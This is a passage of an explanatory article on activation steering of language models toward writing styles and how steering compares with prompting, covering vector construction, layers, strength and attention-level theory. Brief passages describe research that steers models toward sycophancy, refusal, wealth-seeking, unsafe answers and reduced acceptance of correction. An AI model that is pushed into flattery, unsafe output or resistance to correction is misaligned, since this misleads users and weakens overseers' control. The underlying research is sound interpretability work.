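# Steering large language models toward a target style, and how steering compares with prompting

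## Style, prompting and steering: the basic ideas

The same large language model can answer a question cheerfully, stiffly or in something like Shakespeare's English. Most people who want a particular style ask for it in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Another method is activation steering, in which software adds a list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal calculations while it generates its answer. This shifts the output towards a property such as cheerfulness. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list stylistic tendencies among the behaviours that steering vectors reliably change. They also warn that a vector found with one model, task or set of texts may fail on another.

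### What counts as style

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) defines style as "how something is said rather than what is said", and gives emotion, sentiment, politeness, formality and persona as examples. Formality fits this definition well. *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) pairs the informal sentence "The kid is freaking out" with the formal "That child is distressed", which describes the same child in the same state with different wording. Period language also fits, since a line of Shakespeare and its modern translation are meant to have the same meaning.

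Sentiment fits much less well. Mukherjee and Dušek illustrate a change from negative to positive by turning "The food is tasteless" into "The food is delicious", which reverses the claim about the food. An earlier survey, *Text Style Transfer* (2020), acknowledges that whether sentiment counts as style is debatable but includes it, because researchers in the field define a style by whatever labelled texts they have. If one set of reviews is labelled "positive" and another "negative", the difference between the sets is the style. This definition matters for steering because researchers usually compute a steering vector from such sets, and any difference between them can end up in the vector, including a difference in topic.

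A single author's style is the hardest case. It includes word choice, sentence structure and metaphor, as well as how the writer organises and connects paragraphs. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, treat sentiment and emotion as coarse attributes and an individual's style as a finer one. They work with scientific abstracts, where formal conventions leave little room for personal variation. Scientists also tend to write about their own subjects, so a method meant to capture an author's style may capture the subject instead. This problem, called style-content entanglement, can affect both the vector meant to produce a style and the score meant to measure it.

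### Answering in a style and rewriting into a style

Style control covers two tasks, and results from one do not automatically apply to the other. In the first, the model must answer a question or write something new in a certain style. In the second, text style transfer, the model must change the style of an existing text while keeping its content, and the result must read as if a person had written it. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) gives the example of "Please, let us know of your needs", which becomes "What do you want?" in a casual tone.

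An evaluator can compare a rewrite with its source text to check whether the meaning survived. Mukherjee and Dušek note that scores for preserved content tend to fall as scores for style rise. A free answer has no source text to compare it with. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates steering with the question "How is the weather?" and a vector for positive style, which leads to the answer "The weather is great!" This answer matches the target style even if it is false.

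Questions that call for a free answer also differ in how much room they leave for style. "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" has one correct answer and little room for sentiment, while "Describe a piece of artwork" leaves plenty, so Konen and colleagues keep separate lists of the two kinds of question. Some experiments fall between answering and rewriting. Popp and colleagues give the model an outline of a paper and ask for an abstract in a particular author's style. The outline fixes the content but contains no sentences to rewrite.

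### What happens inside the model

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by turning each token into a list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes two updates and adds them on:

numbers after the layer = numbers before it + attention update + feed-forward update

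The running list is the token's residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is the token's activation at that layer. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Qwen3-4B, the model in Popp and colleagues' experiments, has 36 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers. The picture of a stream that every component reads from and adds to comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this picture, the activation at any layer is the token's starting numbers plus the sum of all the updates so far, and a steering vector is one more term in that sum.

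The feed-forward update for each token uses only that token's numbers. Attention connects tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each of a layer's several attention heads gives a weight to every position up to the current one, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the current token's stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

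A prompt acts through attention. If the prompt contains the word "formal", that word has its own activations, and when the model chooses a token fifty places later, attention can bring information from them into the calculation. Steering adds the vector directly to the activations of the text in progress. Both methods change the same activations, which is why *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering whose strength varies from token to token.

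Changing a model's tone of voice by adding a single vector depends on the idea that the model represents tone, at least roughly, as a direction in the space of activations, so that moving further along the direction gives more of that tone. Researchers call this idea, which applies to other properties too, the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite counterexamples.

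### One request, prompted and steered

The usual names for kinds of prompt come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction in words and no example. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. For GPT-3, several typically meant between 10 and 100, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. The names refer only to the number of examples in the prompt, and the model's training text may have included the task many times.

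Suppose someone wants a positive answer to the weather question. The table shows the request in each form. The zero-shot wording follows the instruction that Konen and colleagues used for comparison, and the examples are invented.

| Method | Text that the model receives | Change to the activations from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | How is the weather? Write the answer in a positive manner. | None |
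| One-shot | The same, after one sample question about the soup with the answer "The soup is wonderful!" | None |
| Few-shot | The same, after samples about the soup, the hotel and the train, all with delighted answers | None |
| Steering | How is the weather? | Software adds a vector for positive style at chosen layers |

Brown and colleagues used translation as their illustration, where an example such as "sea otter" and its French equivalent makes the right output clear. An example of style is more ambiguous because it shows a manner and a subject together, and the model may pick up either. Examples of style also don't have to be questions with answers. Popp and colleagues' few-shot prompt contains three abstracts by the author and an instruction to extract the style and apply it.

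Steering also needs examples, but it uses them earlier. Before users ask the first question, somebody has to collect positive and negative texts, run them through the model and compute the vector. After that, the prompt can stay as short as it was.

### How the two methods differ

Whoever writes a prompt has to describe the style in words or find examples to show. Diallo and colleagues see an advantage in using a vector, which consists of numbers, because it can capture stylistic differences in a collection of texts that are difficult to put into words. This is a good argument against zero-shot prompts but a weaker one against few-shot prompts, which don't require anyone to describe the style either. An advantage of words is that they can express conditions and combinations. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that prompting still did better than steering on complex instructions.

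Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, go further and suspect that steering might elicit abilities that prompting cannot. They imagine a model trained on the writings of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model might have everything it needs to write eloquent mathematics, yet no prompt might bring it out, because nothing in the training data was both eloquent and mathematical and the model correctly treats such prose as improbable. Adding to the model's activations might switch on both abilities at once. The thought experiment does not show that real models have abilities that prompts cannot elicit.

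The methods also differ in how a user sets the strength of the style. In a prompt, the user describes it in words. Konen and colleagues point out that the step from "negative" to "extremely negative" is vague, and there is no obvious phrase for a point a third of the way between them. With steering, the strength is a number, λ, that multiplies the vector before the software adds it. It can take any value, and Diallo and colleagues compare it to a fader on a mixing desk. However, the text may not change as smoothly as λ does, and the model sometimes produces nonsense if λ is too large.

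The most practical difference between prompting and steering is access. Anyone who can type into a chatbot can prompt it. Steering requires software that can change the activations while the model runs, which in practice means having the model's weights or using a provider that offers the option. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that adds this ability to vLLM, a program for serving language models. The operator sets the vector, layers and strength in a configuration and can override them for each request.

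### Where steering came from

The term "steering vector" comes from work with a narrower aim than style. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether a vector could make GPT-2 write a specific sentence. They started with a vector of random numbers and adjusted it step by step to make the sentence as probable as possible, without changing the model. When they added the finished vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, given only a start-of-text marker.

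Subramani and colleagues used arithmetic on these vectors to change a sentence's style. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences from restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, multiplied the difference by λ and added it to the vector of a new negative sentence. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at λ = 0.5 or λ = 1, but at λ = 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty", so a gradual increase in λ can change the words suddenly. The method rewrote known sentences, and it was slow because each sentence needed its own optimisation.

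Turner and colleagues skipped the optimisation. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. When they added this difference to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The method needs only one pair of prompts and very little computing time. It can also change the topic of a text as well as its style. With a pair of sentences about weddings, it made the model bring up weddings after an unrelated opening.

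Konen and colleagues used a corpus instead of a pair of prompts. They averaged a model's activations over many sentences with one style label, subtracted the average for the other labels, and called the result a style vector. Their labels covered sentiment, six basic emotions, and Shakespearean versus modern English. Recording the activations took at most eight hours for each dataset, whereas optimising a vector for each sentence, as Subramani and colleagues had done, took 100 to 150 hours. Because a style vector does not depend on any one source sentence, it can be added to the model's activations while it answers any question. Most later work on steering style builds on some version of this averaging method.

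The prompts that steering is compared with vary just as much. Konen and colleagues compare their vectors with one stock sentence added to the end of the question, while Popp and colleagues use a few-shot prompt containing three complete texts by the target author. A vector that beats the stock sentence could easily do worse than a careful description or a good set of examples. It may also match the style better but produce repetitive or garbled text. Experiments therefore need to test which styles steering helps with, how much it lowers text quality, and how good a prompt it can beat.

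## How a style vector is built and applied

The averaging method of Konen and colleagues has two stages. The preparation stage produces the vector, once for each style. In the generation stage, software adds the vector while the model writes. The method requires several choices, some of which change the results a great deal.

### The method step by step

For their sentiment vectors, Konen and colleagues used 542,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp with the labels "positive" and "negative". Their model was Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023 whose activations consist of 4,096 numbers. Preparing a vector for positive style takes four steps:

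1. Run every review through the model and record its activation at each layer.
2. For each layer, average the activations of the positive reviews.
3. Average the activations of all the other reviews in the same way.
4. Subtract the average for the other reviews from the average for the positive ones.

For layer i, the style vector v is therefore

v(i) = average activation for the target style − average activation for the other styles

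With two labels, "the other styles" means the opposite style. With six emotions, the vector for joy is the average for joyful texts minus the average for all angry, sad, fearful, surprised and disgusted texts together.

When the model answers a question, software changes the activation a at each chosen layer, for every token that the model generates:

new a(i) = a(i) + λ × v(i)

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the average activation were (2, 1) for the target style and (1, 3) for the others. The style vector is then (2 − 1, 1 − 3) = (1, −2). If the current activation is (3, 3) and λ is 0.5, the software adds (0.5, −1), and the activation becomes (3.5, 2). With λ = 1 it would become (4, 1), and with λ = −0.5 it would move the opposite way, to (2.5, 4).

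The method shifts every activation by the same amount, so an activation already at the target average of (2, 1) moves past it, to (2.5, 0) when λ = 0.5. A fixed vector can therefore overshoot when the model would have written in the target style anyway.

### Vectors trained to reproduce sentences

Konen and colleagues compared this method with one that needs more computation, based on Subramani and colleagues' sentence vectors. They optimised a vector for each sentence by gradient descent, making many small changes that each reduce the error, until the model reproduced the sentence or 400 rounds had passed. To get a style vector, they averaged the vectors for one style and subtracted the average of the vectors for the other styles.

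Limited computing power restricted training to vectors for three layers and sentences of up to 50 characters, which still took 100 to 150 hours per dataset. Discarding vectors that did not reproduce their sentence well enough left 470 for Yelp, 491 for Shakespeare and 89 for the six emotions together.

The trained vectors took more work to produce but performed worse than recorded activations, which separated positive from negative reviews more cleanly and steered the model more strongly. The trained vectors were also more likely to make the model produce nonsense. One of them, meant to add sadness, made it describe a fictional character as "an elderly woman with a sadly sadly sadly". The trained vectors probably did worse because each has to encode a whole sentence, of which the style is only a small part, and a few hundred sentences are too few for the other content to average out.

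### Why subtract, and why use averages

Adding the average activation of the target style without subtracting anything can move an activation away from that style. In the two-number example, the second number is 1 for texts in the target style and 3 for other texts, so steering should lower it. But adding half of (2, 1) to (3, 3) gives (4, 3.5), which raises it.

Real activations have the same problem because they don't spread evenly around zero. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) describe each activation as the sum of three parts: the property the texts share, a large offset common to all text, and noise that differs from text to text. Averaging removes most of the noise but leaves the offset. To show this, they averaged the activations of fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in a version of GPT-2 and looked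 up the words closest to each average. All three gave the same list, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average for general text, the fantasy vector was closest to "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports vector to words such as "victorious" and "triumph".

A difference between averages is also the best choice in a precise mathematical sense. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of texts, one with the wanted property and one without it. Let d be the difference between the two activations in a pair. A good steering vector v should be close to d for as many pairs as possible, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

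average of ‖d − v‖² = average of ‖d − mean d‖² + ‖mean d − v‖²

Only the last part depends on v, and it is zero when v equals the mean difference. That choice of v may not produce the best text, because the formula measures distance between activations, not how well the text reads.

Im and Li compared this vector, the difference in means, with two common alternatives. One trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. On multiple-choice questions about whether an AI should accept correction, Llama-7B-Chat gave the wanted answer an average probability of 86% with the difference in means, 79% with the classifier direction and 64% with PCA of the differences. They also found the overshooting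 problem on these questions. When the unsteered model already preferred the wanted answer, steering with the difference in means lowered that answer's probability by 44 percentage points. They tested behaviours such as refusal and wealth-seeking, but not writing styles.

PCA's poor result depends partly on how researchers set it up. If every pair differs by the same vector, the differences do not vary, and ordinary PCA finds nothing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, avoid this by also including each difference with its sign reversed. The data then vary most along the shared vector, so PCA can find it.

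### What to compare the target texts with

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of texts have in common, so the choice of comparison texts determines what stays in the vector. A topic can easily remain along with the style. Konen and colleagues used positive and negative restaurant reviews from Yelp. When they steered towards positive style and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the model described "great food", a "delicious breakfast" and home-made meals. Food cancels out only if positive and negative reviews mention it equally often and in similar ways, and happy customers may well write more about it than unhappy ones do.

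Zhang, Liu and colleagues compare each text a user wrote with a neutral one on the same subject, which they get by having GPT-3.5 respond to the same input, such as a product to review. They subtract the activation for GPT-3.5's response from the activation for the user's, then average the differences. Because both responses are about the same subject, the subtraction removes much of the topic. Some content remains, since a customer's review may mention a broken lid that GPT-3.5 could not know about. The vector can also contain differences between people and GPT-3.5 that aren't specific to this user. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a similar contrast but computes a separate vector for each cluster of examples.

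A closer match to the original text is a paraphrase that changes only one aspect of its style. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) have a model rewrite an author's text four times for each aspect, for example by making figurative language literal. They then subtract the activations of the rewrites from those of the original. This works well for tone and vocabulary. Rewrites that change the structure or perspective tend to change other things too, so those vectors are noisier.

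Jorgensen and colleagues' comparison with general text is the most convenient, because it needs no rewriting and no opposite style, which makes it useful for a genre such as fantasy that has no obvious opposite. But it removes only what all texts share, so their fantasy vector changed plot as well as style. With the vector, a story about a boy playing football continued with a magical fairy in the garden.

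### Which text and which token to read

To build a vector for an emoji-heavy style, a person could record the model's activations while it reads an instruction to use emojis, an answer full of emojis, or both. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much this choice matters, using three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights and 20 targets. Seven targets were styles or personas, such as happy, angry, flattering or full of emojis. Eleven were mentioning a given thing, such as coffee, and the other two were refusing to answer and talking nonsense.

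For each kind of source text, Ye and colleagues either took the activation of the last token or averaged the activations of all tokens. They computed and added the vectors in the same way each time, then asked the steered models everyday questions such as "What supports creativity?" An LLM judge counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target property and was still readable. The table gives the success rates, first for all target types and all three models, then for styles and personas alone, using the difference in means on Google's Gemma-2-9B.

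| Text read | All targets, last token | All targets, average of tokens | Styles on Gemma, last token | Styles on Gemma, average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48% | 33% | 93% | 95% |
| Prompt and answer | 25% | 43% | 69% | 97% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% | 79% | 67% |

Overall, the last token of the prompt was the best source, and the answer alone was the worst, even though the answers strongly showed the wanted property. For styles on Gemma, averaging over the prompt and answer was slightly better than using the last token. Leaving out the prompt hurt performance in both comparisons, and Ye and colleagues regard Konen and colleagues' vectors as an example of reading only the answer. The percentages are best cases, because the researchers report the best combination of layers and strength for each source. When they chose these settings on one set of questions and tested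 them on another, the last token of the prompt still beat the average over the answer by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

Their explanation is that a vector steers well if it comes from a moment when the model is about to produce the property. At the end of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and is about to generate the first word of the answer. After the answer, its activations mostly reflect what the text already contains. In the middle of a cheerful answer, the activations reflect the cheerful text so far, but also the cheerfulness the model still has to produce. This would explain why averaging activations over an answer can work for styles.

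To test the explanation, Ye and colleagues used tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the model has nothing left to prepare once the text includes the answer. Vectors from just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included it. In another test, they took vectors averaged over the prompt and answer and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as a vector from just before the answer, which reduced success on Gemma from 52% to 31%.

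The researchers also improved the vectors by changing what they subtracted. They gave the model a prompt with an instruction, three examples and an unfinished answer, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", which the examples made likely to end in "dog". They then subtracted the activation for the unfinished answer alone from the activation for the full prompt. With averaged vectors, this raised success on Gemma to 86%, compared with 60% for an ordinary contrast with neutral examples.

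A vector taken from the end of a prompt is a stored version of that prompt, because somebody has to ask for the style in words. It therefore loses one advantage that style vectors have over prompting, the ability to capture a style nobody knows how to describe. For an individual author, the researcher usually has only finished texts, and the choice of which tokens to build the vector from is then important. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) built vectors that make explanations more or less complicated. When steering towards complicated explanations, averaging over the tokens of the answer gave a difficulty score of 8.4 out of 10, while using only the last token gave 4.3.

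### Which layers to change

Konen and colleagues added their vectors at layers 18, 19 and 20 of Alpaca's 33. A small preliminary study had suggested these layers, and a classifier using their activations could tell positive from negative reviews almost perfectly. However, the classifier was already very accurate from layer three onwards, so a layer where a classifier can detect the style is not necessarily a good place to change it.

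Steering the middle and later layers also worked best in other experiments with models of about the same size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues got their best results from about layer 15 of Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues tried every block of consecutive layers in Qwen2.5-7B and chose layers 18 to 23. Changing the first ten layers had a weaker effect and sometimes damaged the text. A plausible reason is that early layers still process individual words, while changes to the very last layers leave the model few remaining steps in which to adapt.

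The same λ has a stronger effect when the software adds vectors at more layers, because each layer passes its result to the next and the additions accumulate. Diallo and colleagues add vectors at every layer, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues use only one layer.

### How strongly to steer

The simplest choice is one value of λ for all questions and tokens. Values of λ are hard to compare across different set-ups. Konen and colleagues use values around 1, whereas Wang and colleagues first scale the vector to length 1 and then multiply it by up to 40. The right value also depends on the style. Konen and colleagues used 1.6 for a Shakespearean answer but 0.8 for a modern one, presumably because modern English is closer to how the model already writes.

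A fixed λ ignores how much of the style an answer would have had without steering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, calculate the strength for each input. They train a classifier that gives every activation a a score, w · a + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. A higher score means a higher probability that the output will have the wanted property. They use the classifier's direction, w divided by its length ‖w‖, as the steering vector and choose the smallest λ that brings the score up to a target t:

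λ = (t − b − w · a) / ‖w‖, or 0 if the score is already high enough

Suppose w = (3, −4), b = 0 and t = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. The length of w is 5, so the steering vector is (0.6, −0.8). The activation (3, 3) has a score of 9 − 12 = −3, which gives λ = 3/5 = 0.6 and a new activation of (3.36, 2.52) with a score of 0. The activation (4, 2) has a score of 4 and needs no steering. Adjusting λ for each activation prevents a fixed vector's overshooting if the classifier is right. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same idea to remove toxic language, more toxic prompts received stronger steering, but the correlation was weak (0.23 and 0.15 in two versions of the method).

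Tran and colleagues find the strength by trial and error. They raise λ until the model starts repeating itself or fails to finish, then go back to a value that works. This needs no classifier, but the model has to write several versions of each answer.

The strength can also change from token to token. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) compared several schedules on Mistral-7B, steering it towards other languages, formal or informal style, and safe or unsafe answers. Steering only the first token often failed. When the model was steered this way towards Italian and asked in English to name two types of desert, it began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, writing "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering kept the answer in Italian at λ = 1 but produced nonsense at λ = 4. Lowering λ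 steadily through the answer had a similar effect on style to constant steering and damaged fluency less. For formality, though, even weak steering made the text noticeably less natural by the paper's measure, whether λ was constant or falling.

Scalena and colleagues then set λ automatically at every token. Their method calculates the probabilities of the next token without steering and with strong steering (λ = 2). The difference between the two becomes the new λ, up to a maximum of 2. If the answer is already in Italian, the model will probably continue in Italian either way, so λ drops to almost zero. In practice, the method steered strongly for the first few tokens and weakly after that. This takes extra computation for every token. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* also sets the strength for each token, but it learns the strength from the effect of prompts.

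### Combining several vectors

The simplest way to steer towards two properties at once, such as a formal style that is also easy to understand, is to add a vector for each. Wang and colleagues did this with formality and difficulty. Both scores changed smoothly, but not independently. Steering towards difficult explanations also made them more formal, and steering towards formality made them more difficult. The two properties often occur together in real texts, so their vectors probably overlap.

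Zhang, Wang and colleagues deal with such overlaps by solving for all the strengths together. They set a target probability for each property and look for the smallest total amount of steering that meets all the targets. With this method, formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable as they increased the amount of sports in film reviews. Adding vectors with fixed strengths changed formality and sentiment a lot but hardly changed the amount of sports.

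Tran and colleagues build vectors for seven aspects of an author's style, including tone, sentence structure and figurative language, and use the four that worked best in preliminary tests. These vectors share a large component but also have parts that point in opposite directions. An ordinary average keeps what they share and cancels much of the rest, so Tran and colleagues give more weight to large entries and to vectors that agree with the others. In tests on Reddit and Twitter posts, their method matched the authors' styles more closely than a single vector built by contrast with other styles or with neutral text. Their method also chose λ separately for each input, which may explain part of the gain.

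### Other ways to find a direction

A style vector can be taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions, called features, out of a very large set. Some features correspond to recognisable properties, which may include a style. Ye and colleagues ran examples of a style through the model, looked for features that were active in all of them, and tried each one as a steering vector. On Gemma, the best features succeeded for up to 86% of the style answers, compared with 97% for the difference in means. The approach also requires an autoencoder already trained for the model, and they found no suitable one for Qwen2.5-7B.

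Another option is to train on responses in the wanted style. Im and Li mention a method that adjusts a vector by gradient descent until the model assigns higher probability to the wanted responses than to unwanted ones. Wang and colleagues instead use LoRA to train a copy of the model to write formally, run the same text through the copy and the original, and subtract the activations. Because both models process the same words, the subtraction removes the topic without matching pairs of texts. They then filter out noise with PCA and combine the differences in a way that limits the influence of unusual texts. The training helped only moderately. Steering towards complicated explanations reached a difficulty score of 8.4, compared with 8.0 for an ordinary difference in means over the same kind of tokens.

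All of these methods must be repeated for each new style. Alternatively, a second network can learn to predict the vector from a few sample texts, as Popp and colleagues do for the styles of individual scientists. One way to train such a network is to give it texts by many authors, add the vectors it produces to the language model, and adjust the network until the steered model assigns a higher probability to each author's real writing. The trained network can then produce a vector for a new author from a few texts in a single run, without a contrast set or further training. Most of the work is in collecting texts by enough authors beforehand, and the prediction may be poor for a writer unlike any of them.

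## Theory: when steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt

A prompt and a style vector change the same activations, so researchers can compare the two sets of changes directly. Steering can copy only part of what a prompt does, and the conditions for this hold only roughly when a model writes a real answer.

### The steering inside a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte measure what a prompt does to each token of an answer. Suppose a user remarks that holidays have become too commercial, and the prompt also tells the model to flatter the user. The model writes a flattering answer. The researchers then run the finished answer through the model again, this time without the instruction, and subtract:

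prompt's effect on a token = activation with the instruction − activation without it

Both runs contain the same answer, word for word, so the difference in their activations comes from the instruction. This difference is one vector for each token at each layer. Adding these vectors at a layer of the second run would recreate the prompted activations there exactly, so every prompt is by definition a form of steering. That doesn't make prompts easy to imitate, because the vectors may differ for every token and every answer.

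Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. For this to equal a prompt's effect at some layer, two assumptions must hold:

- **Single direction:** the prompt moves the activations of all tokens along the same line.
- **Equal size:** the prompt moves them all equally far.

The single-direction assumption is plausible if the linear representation hypothesis is roughly right. The equal-size assumption is false. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic strongly affected some tokens and hardly affected others, and Heyman and Vandeputte found the same unevenness with other traits and models. The effect was strong at sentence markers and at "branching points", where the answer could become either flattering or not. An instruction presumably has little effect in the middle of a stock phrase, where the next words are already largely determined.

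The prompt's effect also varied between layers. In some layers it added almost nothing new except on the first few tokens of the question, while in the layers between them it affected many more tokens. The total effect began to level off at about the layer already used for single-layer steering. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, that layer was either the last one where the prompt made a large new contribution or the one just after it. This may partly explain why steering vectors work well in the middle of a model, where the prompt they imitate would already have had most of its effect.

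### Learning a strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction but drop the equal size. Their replacement model, a small add-on that imitates one instruction, calculates a strength s for each token from the token's own activation a:

new a = a + λ × s(a) × v

s(a) = w · a + b, or 0 if that is negative

Training sets the vector v, the weights w and the constant b, while λ still controls the overall strength. Suppose v = (1, −2), w = (1, −1), b = 0 and λ = 0.5. The activation (3, 1) has a strength of 2, so the software adds 0.5 × 2 × (1, −2) = (1, −2). The activation (1, 3) has a strength of −2, which counts as 0, so the software leaves that activation unchanged.

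A token's activation should contain enough information to set the steering strength. A token receives information from a prompt only through attention, and the amount depends on how well the token's query vector matches the prompt's key vectors. If the instruction is always the same, its key vectors are roughly constant, and w can take their place.

To train a replacement model for a trait, the researchers combined 20 questions with five instructions and sampled ten answers for each pair, which gave 1,000 answers. They discarded answers that an LLM judge found incoherent or that showed no sign of the trait, according to the judge. They then adjusted v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones at the steered layer and all later layers. Because the replacement model is trained only on prompts that worked, it can do better than the average prompt, as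 it did on some benchmarks.

To measure how closely each method copies a prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte divide the error by the size of the prompt's effect. A score of 0 means a perfect copy, and a score of 1 means the activations are as far from the prompted ones as they would be without steering. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, a replacement model that steered every layer copied the prompt best. From layer 10 onwards, its error was clearly smaller than the difference between two prompts that asked for sycophancy in different words.

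Methods that steer a single layer did much worse at the layer where they add the vector. Their error there rose above 1, which means the activations were less like the prompted ones than without steering. In later layers the error fell below 1. The model's own calculations seem to spread the addition over the right tokens, which helps explain how a constant vector can work even though no prompt acts like one.

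Even when steering closely reproduces a prompt's effect, we cannot infer from it how the prompt works. In Llama-3.2-3B, constant and token-specific steering at every layer produced similar activations with vectors that pointed in very different directions. Training adjusts the vectors for all layers together, so the vector at one layer can cancel an error from the previous layer.

The single-direction assumption also has limits. For several formatting instructions, training hardly reduced the error, which suggests that these prompts move activations along more than one direction. An instruction to write three sections also includes a number, which a vector for "several sections" can't represent. According to the summary for general readers that accompanies *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions, not full system prompts, the longer instructions that developers give a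 chatbot. An author's style is probably more like a long list of instructions than like sycophancy, so one direction may not be enough to reproduce it.

### Matching one added prompt token

Another approach starts from attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values, where a token's value is a list of numbers carrying the information the head gathers from it. A token's weight depends on how well its key, another list of numbers, matches a query computed from the token being processed. Keys and values are both computed from activations, so steering a token's activations changes how much attention the token receives and what it contributes.

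Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that adding a vector to a single token can sometimes replace a prompt. For one attention head, one query and a context with fixed activations, adding a suitable vector to the last input token gives exactly the same output as appending one more prompt token. This holds if some direction changes the last token's attention weight without changing its value vector.

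In an example where values are single numbers, the unprompted output is 1. Either adding a token or steering the last token raises it to 3.

| Case | Context token | Last token | Added prompt token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | weight 1, value 0 | weight 1, value 2 | None | (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 |
| Prompted | weight 1, value 0 | weight 1, value 2 | weight 2, value 5 | (0 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 3 |
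| Steered | weight 1, value 0 | weight 3, value 4 | None | (0 + 12) / 4 = 3 |

The steered token has the same effect as two tokens with weights 1 and 2 and values 2 and 5. Its weight is the sum of their weights, 3, and its value is the weighted average of their values, (1 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 3 = 4.

A single vector has to produce both changes, so Zhu and Zhu build it from two parts. The prompt token has two thirds of the pair's weight, so the first part moves the last token's activation two thirds of the way towards the prompt token's activation. This gives the correct value of 4, but it raises the weight only to about 1.59. Weights depend exponentially on the match between query and key, so moving two thirds of the way from a weight of 1 to a weight of 2 gives 2 to the power of 2/3. The second part points in the direction that does not change the value, and it multiplies the weight by the missing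 factor of about 1.89.

The condition is usually easy to meet. A head's value has far fewer dimensions than the activation, so many changes to the activation leave the value unchanged. The theorem requires only that one of these changes affect the weight.

### Why longer prompts are harder to match

The vector in the example suits one query, but each new token of an answer has its own query. Suppose a later token gives the prompt token a weight of 4 instead of 2, while the other weights stay at 1. The prompted output becomes (0 + 2 + 20) / 6, or about 3.67. The weighted average of the last token's value and the prompt token's value is now 4.4, but the steered token's value is still 4. Even if the steered token's weight rose to the correct total of 5, the output would be 20 / 6, or about 3.33.

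Steering still matches the prompt on a new query if two ratios stay the same. The first is the prompt token's weight relative to the last token's, and the second is the steered weight relative to the original one. Each ratio depends on one direction in the space of queries, so changes in all other directions don't affect the match. In a head whose queries have 128 numbers, a common size, the query can therefore change in at least 126 independent directions without affecting the match. Zhu and Zhu show that when a query moves in a direction that does affect it, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance.

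They also prove a version of the theorem for several prompt tokens and several steered tokens, with the same vector applied at each steered position. An exact match still exists for any one query, but it is more fragile because more ratios have to stay the same. The number of harmful directions can be as large as the number of prompt tokens plus the number of steered tokens. Matching a ten-token instruction by steering one token can therefore involve up to 11 harmful directions. A few-shot prompt with three complete abstracts, like the one in Popp and colleagues' experiments, has hundreds of tokens, so all 128 directions could be harmful. A fixed vector could then match the prompt only approximately, at best, for most queries.

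Steering more tokens does not solve this, because each one can add another harmful direction. Zhu and Zhu tested the geometry on 100 examples with the open model OLMo 3 7B. More prompt tokens or more steered tokens left fewer safe directions and tended to produce larger errors. The error was close to zero when the query stayed in the safe region and grew as the query moved away. The proofs leave out two parts of a real model, the rescaling of activations and the encoding of word order, but the pattern held in the experiment, which included both.

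### From one attention head to a whole answer

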